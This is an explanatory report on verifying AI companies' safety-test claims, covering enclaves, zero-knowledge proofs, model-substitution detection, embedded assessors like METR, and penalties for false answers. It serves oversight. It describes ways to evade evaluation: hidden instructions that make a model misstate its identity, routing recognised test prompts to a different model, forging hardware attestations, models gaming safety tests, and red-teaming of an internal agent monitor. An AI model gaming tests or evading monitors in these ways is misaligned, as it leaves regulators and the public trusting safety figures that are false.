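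Newer GPUs have a secure mode of their own, which removes most of the delay. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar 8-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia H100 chip. The secure mode reduced the model's output by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, when it handled 64 requests at a time, and by 15% when it handled one.

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported what they believe is the first such test of a company's private model with another organization's private requests. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The requests were a reserve set from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. The nonprofit AVERI conducted the test, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second one with its own requests. Two years earlier, a trial of the same approach with Anthropic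 and Britain's AI Safety Institute had used GPT-2, a 2019 model, and five test items.

The 2026 method also lets both sides keep some of their code secret. Each can black out parts of its program, and software confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Nothing runs until both sides approve. Whoever rents the machine can switch it off, but has no other advantage.

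AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the attestation. Some of its code was proprietary, and AVERI agreed to proceed without inspecting all of it. That may be acceptable between partners, but a regulator that suspects a company of cheating should not let it host the test and verify the attestation.

The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published an attack called TEE.fail. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000. On Intel servers, they also forged attestations. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a company has in its own data center. A regulator should therefore insist on a data center that neither side controls.

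The largest models don't yet fit on the hardware used for this kind of test. The Gemini test ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a one-terabyte model would need at least 13 of them. Trask and colleagues name secure GPU clusters as their next step. They found that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing speed does.

The table shows how much of the sample claim a regulator could prove with each method.

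| Part of the claim | Hashes lodged in advance | Test in an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The company has not changed the file since | This file produced the answers |
| The 1,000 requests | Nobody added or removed any later | The model received exactly these |
| Number of runs | Nobody deleted a logged run | This session had exactly 1,000 |
| No internet access | The planned settings | The loaded software had no open connection |
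| 10 harmful answers | The grading rules stayed the same | The agreed grading program counted 10 |
| 2% limit | The company set it before the test | The same, if the program contains the limit |
| Strong elicitation | Only what the company planned | Only what the testers did |
| "Safe to release" | Nothing | Nothing |

The entry on harmful answers applies only if a program does the grading. AVERI's staff graded Gemini's answers themselves after decrypting them, and a chip can't verify a person's judgment. But the enclave makes it much harder for a company to rehearse, because the company never sees the requests. The regulator only has to make sure that every session goes into the public log, so that nobody can repeat the test and keep only the best result.

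### Proofs that keep the weights secret

With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can show that it did a computation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. Software rewrites the model as a long list of equations, one for each step of arithmetic. The company publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash, then runs the model and produces a proof that its numbers satisfy all the equations. The checker tests random combinations of the equations instead of repeating the computation, and this would almost certainly reveal a false step. Because the guarantee is mathematical, nobody has to trust a chip maker.

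*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to apply this to whole evaluations of many kinds of model. The company proves each answer separately and bundles the proofs, so anyone can confirm that one fixed set of weights achieved the published score. A language model needs a proof for every token. For a toy model with 250,000 parameters, each proof took 46 minutes. At that rate, a single machine would need about 26 years for the 300,000 tokens in the example above.

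Two systems from November 2026 are far faster. Anthropic built FlashProve with academic and industry partners and announced it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai built the other and describes it in *Sable* (2026).

| | South and colleagues, 2024 | FlashProve, 2026 | Sable, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | nanoGPT | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
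| Parameters | 250,000 | 400 billion | 32 billion |
| Time to prove | 46 minutes per token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 2.7 seconds | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | Yes | No |

The only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve still needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. That would be far too much for every customer's request but manageable for a test of 1,000 requests. The company must also commit to the weights once per model, which takes 39 minutes.

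Solberg, who is promoting a rival system, lists several limits of FlashProve. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and modern models often write far more than that before they answer. By default, each proof confirms only the one token the model rated most likely. An optional setting checks a whole reply by a looser standard. FlashProve also can't check replies in which the model picks its words partly at random, as chatbots normally do. A test limited to the most likely words could produce a different failure rate from the one customers experience.

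Sable's proofs cover whole replies, including the random choices made in generating them, and cost 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens. Proving 1,000 requests of that length would cost $64 and take one GPU about 26 hours. But each proof leaks a little information about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would give away a private model. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public, but a regulator could download and test those directly.

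Both systems also prove something about a slightly altered model. Ordinary AI arithmetic involves rounding that varies from machine to machine, so the developers first convert the model to whole numbers. Solberg found that the converted Qwen model's top choice of token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. A company would have to serve the converted version to its customers, or show that it refuses harmful requests as often as the original does. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the conversion and handles random choices, but a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. The argument that this system keeps secret information hidden is also incomplete.

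Checking only a sample of the computation takes less computing power than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the company commits to all the intermediate numbers and then reveals those along one path through the model. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system took 388 seconds to produce a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model. The method gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof, and the company has to reveal some of its weights.

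With all these proofs, the company runs the model and therefore sees the regulator's requests, which enclaves can keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs protect only the company's secret, so a regulator that relies on secret requests would have to write new ones for every test.

*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organization FAR.AI, describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. FlashProve's speed supports that view. But its developers warn that their paper, the computer-checked mathematics and the running code may not match exactly, so a regulator should have experts review the code before relying on it in a case against a company.

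### Is the model on sale the one that passed?

Even a perfect proof of a test result is of little use to the public if the company sells a different model from the one tested. Suppose the tested version complies with 1% of harmful requests, but to save money the company sends a tenth of its traffic to a cheaper version that complies with 12%. The service as a whole would then comply with 2.1% of harmful requests, which is over the limit.

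A regulator can compare the tested version's answers with the public version's, as in a retest, to look for signs that the company substituted one model for another. It then pools the two sets of answers and randomly splits them many times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large.

Cai and colleagues tried this and several other checks, with discouraging results. Programs trained to tell a model's text from that of its compressed version were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The shuffling test could detect compression in a large model, but not when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version. Asking a model for its name revealed at most its family, and a hidden instruction could make it give a false name. A dishonest company could also recognize well-known test prompts and send only those to the model it claimed to use.

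Replies can fail to match even when a company is honest. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services running the same open model, set to always choose the most likely word. The replies never exactly matched those from their own copy, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Comparing word probabilities is more sensitive than comparing text, but in March 2025 OpenAI gave customers only the 20 highest for each word and Anthropic gave none.

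*API-TAIL* (2026) reports better results from text alone. Its test measures how unusual each reply would be for the model the company claims to use. In a trial with 143,955 replies, the test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time for each of 26 honest services. When a tenth of the replies came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. This is accurate enough to justify questioning a company but not fining it. The trial used open models of about 30 billion parameters. To check a private model, the regulator would need the company or an enclave to calculate how likely the model was to produce each reply.

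Cryptographic proofs could eventually give a firmer answer. South and colleagues suggest challenging the company to prove that the right model produced replies it has already sent to customers. If one reply in ten came from the wrong model, 29 randomly chosen challenges would have a 95% chance of including at least one such reply. The company would need to store what the proof requires for every reply, because it would not know which ones the regulator would pick. Enclaves can serve the same purpose by signing each reply as the customer receives it.

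### A valid proof of a weak test

None of these methods can show that the test was good or that the elicitation was adequate. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

The company might also have a more dangerous model that it never submitted for testing. A proof about one file doesn't cover the company's other files. This gap is serious because the model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. To find such a model, a regulator would need records, witnesses or its own people on site.

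Supporters can reply that narrowing a dispute to these points is already useful. Much of the argument over OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was about which version and settings had produced the published score, and a signed record would have settled that in minutes. Schnabl and colleagues add that their system prevents honest mistakes, such as mixing up two results or releasing the wrong version. The regulator's few experts could then spend their time on whether the requests were hard enough.

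The reply is convincing for hashes, which cost almost nothing and which regulators could require now. For enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs, whether it is convincing depends on whether people understand what the proof covers. A company could advertise a "cryptographically verified" result of 1%, and many customers would take that to mean the model is safe. A regulator that accepts such a proof should therefore require the company to publish, next to the figure, what kinds of requests the testers sent and how many times they tried each.

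## Placing examiners inside the company

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a company with access close to that of its staff. They can ask about models and test runs that no cryptographic proof covers. In the sample claim, an assessor might find the 400 missing runs in the company's logs or hear about them from the engineer who dropped them. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit embedded assessors in autumn 2026.

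### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), they would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. On October 15, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members.

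OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI models) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings). Outside teams had tested early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to OpenAI, but an embedded assessor can also examine how the company itself works.

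| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Depends on each assessor's agreed scope |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Depends on each assessor's agreed scope |
| Payment | METR takes no cash but accepts free use of the models | The same for METR |
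| Publication | METR publishes its own findings | Each assessor publishes independently |
| Company's control over reports | No veto; can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

The information Anthropic may redact includes customer data, communications with lawyers and details of how its models are built, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. OpenAI's right to redact "confidential information" sounds broader, because almost everything an AI company hasn't published is confidential. That right could cover an earlier test result of 2.4%, for example.

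An agreed scope can also keep an assessor away from a problem. If OpenAI asks someone to study how it monitors its agents, that person may have no reason to look for test runs the company left out of its answers. Companies replace their models often, so a report published late may describe a model no longer in use.

Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators, which include SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

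### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Before the October announcement, METR had begun its most important work at Anthropic, which was to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. If models do more and more of the work of building new models, a company may develop dangerous abilities in its models faster than it can test for them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on this question from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on staff numbers, computing power and the use of AI in research. They also saw test scores for unreleased Anthropic models and the company's forecasts for a future one.

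The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast it had risen since. The newer rate was 1.9 times the older one, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

The answer depends a good deal on how METR analyzes the data. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

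METR combined this measurement with everything else it had seen and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) left out the limit to well-specified tasks when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how well the result applies to messier work.

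METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On the 1.9 estimate, that is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR has less support for this share than for the measurement, and it believes other causes mattered more in late 2025.

An outsider without access could not have made the same measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see steady progress with one jump, at Claude Mythos. Including the unreleased models makes that interpretation much harder to defend. It also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to 1.9.

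### What the August risk report left out

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

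Using one of the leading indicators in the private version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A reader of the public version could reasonably have guessed 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that Anthropic thought it might have passed two. The difference mattered because a doubling is part of the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, and the company told investors in November that it had met that threshold.

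The public sentence was probably true as a statement of Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how uncertain that estimate was, so it may have been a misstatement by omission. In Anthropic's defense, METR agreed with the report's more important conclusion, that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe.

An earlier review shows how much the extra access helped. In May, METR (2026) examined the same part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample and coarse, poorly framed questions. For that review, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This was enough to show that Anthropic's argument was weak, and by the autumn METR also had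 the data to make its own estimate.

In a December 4 letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions (White 2026, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

### When readers cannot see the evidence

Readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors speed up their work. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material includes the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down.

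For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In October it announced much narrower categories for redaction, so METR's future reports may contain more evidence. However, one of those categories is how Anthropic builds its models, so many of the figures that would help a competitor could still be redacted.

METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and identify which findings depended on that evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore conclude that people who saw the data believe progress has roughly doubled, and can examine the part of the argument based on test scores. They cannot judge whether METR gave the redacted evidence the right weight.

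This matters more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to put it together. Another competent team might therefore have reached a different answer. Mowshowitz suspects that the redacted case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That is possible, but METR's description doesn't establish it.

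It also matters which answer would have suited the company. Anthropic was about to sell shares when METR published its report. News of faster progress might worry regulators, but it might also please investors, so a finding that Anthropic accepts does not necessarily hurt it.

Byrne's committee had asked about the redactions on November 27. White refused to give it the unredacted report or the missing information because the information was commercially sensitive. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. British parliamentary committees can formally order people to produce documents, but they have few practical ways to punish a San Francisco company that refuses.

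The FTC or the European Commission could use its legal powers to demand the unredacted report and the data behind it, then ask other experts to repeat the analysis without knowing METR's answer. If those experts also got about two, the regulator could say so publicly without revealing anything useful to a competitor. Anthropic would find it harder to object because confidentiality rules keep companies' answers from the public.

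The regulator could also check what METR did not see. According to Lorica, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR's staff could not force an unwilling employee to talk, or search the company's messages for evidence that someone had withheld a file from them. The FTC could demand those messages and question employees under oath. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to find out what the company knows.

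### Examiners whom the company can't send away

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the biggest ones. The examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank pays for this supervision through compulsory fees and cannot end it over a finding it dislikes. Anthropic, by contrast, chose METR and could presumably end METR's access.

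METR can publish its findings, which gives it one advantage over bank examiners. Their reports are secret, and even the bank usually may not release them. The public may therefore learn more about Anthropic from METR than about a bank from the OCC, although the OCC can do more about a problem.

Legal access doesn't guarantee that examiners will notice a problem. In the "London Whale" case of 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on complex bets on companies' debts while the OCC had dozens of examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had repeatedly broken its own risk limits and had failed to give the OCC some of its regular reports. The OCC had received other reports of broken limits but did not follow up on them. AI companies also set their own limits, such as the 2% in the sample claim, and examiners can enforce those limits only if they read the companies'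 reports.

Illinois has chosen independent audits instead of resident examiners. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require large AI developers to undergo one every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that stops working with its auditor will have to find another, so it can't avoid scrutiny by ending the contract. But a yearly audit may come after the company has replaced the model, and nobody yet knows how demanding the first audits will be.

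The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which most of the leading developers have signed, also calls for outside evaluation. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to test models with systemic risk themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders test them too. They can skip the outside test if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search early and cannot find qualified evaluators. The second exception could become important because there are few evaluators, and a company in no hurry to find one has little reason to help train more.

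The Code mainly covers testing a model, while bank examiners look at how the whole institution works. A regulator would want both for a disputed 1% figure. An outside test could show that the figure is too low, and someone with access to the company's files could find out why.

### How much an audit can promise

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which would make these arrangements easier to compare. The levels depend on how much auditors can see and how far they have to rely on the company's word.

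| Level | What the auditors do | How far they rely on the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examine particular systems for a limited time, with some non-public information | Heavily |
| 2 | See much more non-public information and examine the organization as well as its models | Less, because they can check important statements |
| 3 | Examine the company more deeply and more continuously | Little |
| 4 | Verify the company's statements continuously, by methods designed to withstand deception | Hardly at all; the audit can rule out significant deception |

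Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the few leading ones.

METR's access at Anthropic was probably closest to the second level, but METR studied one question about one company, and an audit would cover much more. At that level, auditors can catch a mistake or a flattering summary, as METR did with the August report. A company might still deceive them by hiding a model.

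The levels would also help readers of the sample claim. "Independently audited" could mean that someone spent a week reading documents the company had selected, or that auditors spent months going through its logs. If the company had to name the level next to the 1% figure, customers would have some idea how thorough the audit was.

### Friends, funders and a shortage of people

Gyges doesn't think METR can be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research center that also hosts such employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR's staff from auditing Anthropic.

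He also objects to how METR is funded. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which those companies sell. Part of its recent funding came through a program of the research organization RAND, which received money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR may meet the financial part, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The operational part is harder to meet, because METR couldn't do this work if companies stopped giving it access.

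METR's published record is the best evidence against the charge of capture. METR said that one Anthropic risk report didn't support its conclusion and that the next one understated the acceleration. A captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet about both. But both reports concerned a risk that METR considered low. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR told Anthropic to delay a valuable product, when social ties and revocable access would matter most.

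Banking offers some remedies. Regulators move examiners between banks so that they don't grow too close to any one bank, and US law bars many senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the regulator. An industry-wide fee could fund AI evaluators, so that no company would set its own evaluator's pay. These measures would make evaluators less dependent on one company, though they can't stop people in a small field from knowing each other.

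The field is very small. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35. The study of Anthropic's research took about 27 person-weeks, or a little over half a person-year. Answering ten such questions a year for a regulator at each of six companies would take about 32 full-time people, nearly as many as METR employs. METR also works with OpenAI and says it gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. The AI Office could therefore ask METR to check an answer that METR had helped a company prepare.

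Even so, a few people with a narrow task can find a lot. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR had done a similar test at Anthropic in March with one person. A regulator with few experts would learn more by giving them tasks like these than by asking them to certify that a whole company is safe.

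Companies worry that every additional person with access could leak their secrets. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR believes nobody got any sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. Having assessors work on the company's own laptops helps because confidential files can stay on the company's systems. But the company could then also see which files the assessors open, which a regulator investigating possible deception would not want.

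### Should evaluators need a license?

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a license. Safety advocates said it was weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

Without licenses, anyone can call themselves an evaluator, and a company under pressure can hire the one most likely to approve its model. Accounting had a similar problem. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Congress responded in 2002 by requiring auditors of listed companies to register with a new board that inspects their work. It also banned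 them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

Accountants, however, already had detailed standards to apply. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI safety has nothing comparable. She points out that companies don't make standardized safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may also do well on a safety test only because its training taught it to game such tests. She therefore considers talk of "auditing" premature and thinks companies should publish more of the evidence so that researchers can work out what the standards should be.

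Her argument is strongest for broad claims, such as that a model is safe to release. A claimed failure rate of 1% is much easier to check, as long as the company discloses how it got the number. When Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

A licensing exam today would have to test knowledge that the field hasn't agreed on, and could exclude some of the few people able to do the work. A government could also refuse or withdraw a license to punish an evaluator for its findings. This is a real risk in the United States, where a judge has found that the FTC probably retaliated against a nonprofit for its criticism.

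Congress could set rules on evaluators' independence before there is agreement on how to measure risk. It could let anyone evaluate AI models but require evaluators to register, disclose their funding and personal ties, and hold no shares in the companies they examine. It could also bar a company from dismissing an evaluator over a critical finding. Anthropic already accepts some of these conditions in its own criteria for evaluators, so it would have difficulty arguing that those are unreasonable legal requirements.

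## Penalties for false, incomplete or missing answers

Suppose a regulator has obtained the log of 1,400 runs and can show that the company in the sample claim left 400 of them out of its answer. The penalty the company could face depends mainly on which law the regulator used to request the information. Some laws punish careless mistakes, while others require proof that someone lied.

### What each law punishes

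Under Section 10 of the FTC Act, a company that misses the deadline for a report required by a 6(b) order gets a notice from the FTC. If the report is still missing 30 days later, the company owes a fixed sum for each further day. Congress set that sum at $100 in 1914. The FTC raised it from $680 to $698 in January 2025 to account for inflation, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It was still $698 in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), probably because of White House budget guidance that the Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026) cites as the reason for freezing that agency's own penalties.

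Section 10 also makes it a crime to willfully make a false statement in a required report, punishable by up to three years in prison. The 1914 law capped the fine at $5,000, but a general sentencing law now allows up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for a company, or twice what the offender gained.

The federal false-statements law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, is broader because it applies to any material lie to a federal agency, sworn or not, including one in an email to FTC staff. It also covers hiding a material fact through a "trick, scheme, or device". The maximum prison term is normally five years. Only the Justice Department can prosecute either crime, so the FTC would have to persuade it to take the case.

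Neither crime covers carelessness. A company whose graders honestly missed 11 harmful answers has committed no offense, and it owes no daily fine because it filed its report on time.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company for refusing an Article 91 request for information, or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, even if the company was only negligent. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if the company refuses to let the Commission test its model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

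California's SB 53 penalizes false statements even if no regulator asked for them. A large developer can owe up to $1 million for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its own safety framework. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company that sincerely believed its 1% figure but never checked its graders' work might meet the first condition but not the second.

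New York lawmakers revised the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, but set a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations. In Britain, a company must answer Ofcom accurately, and knowingly or recklessly giving a false answer is also a crime. Australian companies must answer eSafety's questions as fully as they can.

| Law | What it punishes | State of mind | Maximum | Who enforces it |
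|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 10 | Not filing a required report | None required | $698 a day, starting 30 days after notice | US government, in a civil suit |
| FTC Act, section 10 | False statement in a required report | Willful | Three years in prison and a fine | Justice Department |
| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Material lie to a federal agency, or concealment | Knowing and willful | Usually five years in prison and a fine | Justice Department |
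| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Refused, incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer | Intent or negligence | 3% of turnover or €15 million | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | False statement about catastrophic risk; missing report | None required, but good-faith exception for statements | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | False statement; missing report | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million | State attorney general |
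| Britain's Online Safety Act | Late, incomplete or inaccurate answer | None required for a fine | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million | Ofcom |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | False answer | Knowing or reckless | Two years in prison | Criminal courts |
| Australia's Online Safety Act | Answer less complete than the company could give | None required | About A$825,000 for a company | eSafety, through the Federal Court |

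A civil investigative demand carries no automatic fine, and a company risks punishment only if it disobeys a court order enforcing the demand. The Schatz-Warner bill would introduce daily fines, but Congress has not passed it.

### TikTok's wrong number

In July 2023, Ofcom used its powers over video-sharing services to ask TikTok how many teenagers had its parental controls switched on. Ofcom wanted to publish the answer in a report on child safety. TikTok replied on September 4. At the end of October, Ofcom sent TikTok the figures it planned to print and asked it to confirm them.

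According to Ofcom's *Final Decision On the breach and penalty in respect of TikTok’s compliance* (2024), a team at TikTok noticed anomalies in the system that produced the figures on November 10. Three days later, TikTok asked Ofcom to keep the figures confidential but did not question their accuracy. It did not tell Ofcom about the problem until December 1, and Ofcom had to cut the figures from its report, which came out two weeks later.

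TikTok supplied new data in March 2024, almost seven months after its first answer. The original figures had been too low, which made TikTok's safety record look worse than it was. Ofcom's *How are TikTok, Snap and Twitch protecting children from harmful videos?* (2023, later updated) reports that 4% to 5% of TikTok's British teenage users had the controls on in February 2024. Ofcom had asked about April to June 2023, but the replacement source kept data for a different length of time. An AI company that deletes its test logs could also leave a regulator without data for the period it asked about.

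Ofcom found no evidence that TikTok had acted deliberately or recklessly. It fined TikTok £2.5 million for failing to check the data and for the three-week delay, then took off 25% because TikTok admitted liability and settled. TikTok paid £1.875 million. Before the discount, the fine was 0.56% of the revenue figure TikTok had supplied, and the legal maximum was 5%.

### X's blank answers

eSafety sent Twitter 31 questions in February 2023 about how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. Twitter merged into X Corp three weeks later, and X replied on the deadline, March 29. It left five questions and sub-questions blank and answered others only in part. eSafety listed the gaps eight days later, and X filled them on May 5.

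eSafety fined X Corp A$610,500 in October 2023, according to Cosoleto's *Elon Musk’s X Corp loses court challenge*. X argued that it did not have to answer a notice addressed to Twitter, but lost in October 2024 and again on appeal in July 2025. It admitted the violation in May 2026. In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026), Justice Wheelahan of the Federal Court of Australia approved an agreed penalty of A$650,000, close to the A$687,500 maximum at the time, plus A$100,000 toward eSafety's costs. The penalty was worth about US$465,000, according to JURIST's *Australia federal court orders X to pay $465,000 fine* (2026).

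X fought the original fine for almost three years, which added A$39,500 to it, plus legal costs. A company that wanted to delay an embarrassing answer might consider that cheap. The delay did eSafety less harm in X's case because X had supplied the missing answers within weeks.

The judge noted that the parties could have argued at length about whether X had been "capable of" answering, but X's admission made that unnecessary. Neither regulator had to prove what the right answer was, because X had left visible blanks and TikTok had withdrawn its own number. A regulator would have no such evidence if a company sent a complete, plausible but false answer about a safety test.

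Ofcom also fines companies for answering late. In May 2026, it fined Youngtek, which runs pornography sites, £600,000, including £100,000 for missing the deadline on an information notice, according to LNB News' *Ofcom fines Youngtek Solutions £600,000 for UK Online Safety Act 2023 breaches* (2026).

### Cases against AI companies

As of early December 2026, no developer of leading AI models was known to have been punished for a false claim about a safety test. The FTC and the European Commission were still investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

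Regulators have acted against smaller companies over accuracy figures, but haven't fined them. In 2025, the FTC accused Workado of advertising that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, when an independent test had found it was 53% accurate on ordinary text. The settlement required Workado to have evidence for future claims. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but a company that violates a final order can be fined up to $53,088 per violation. In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes hospital records, over its claim of fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

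At least one AI company has been fined for not answering. In November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a site that made fake nude images, £5,000 for ignoring an information request and another £50,000 for lacking age checks.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

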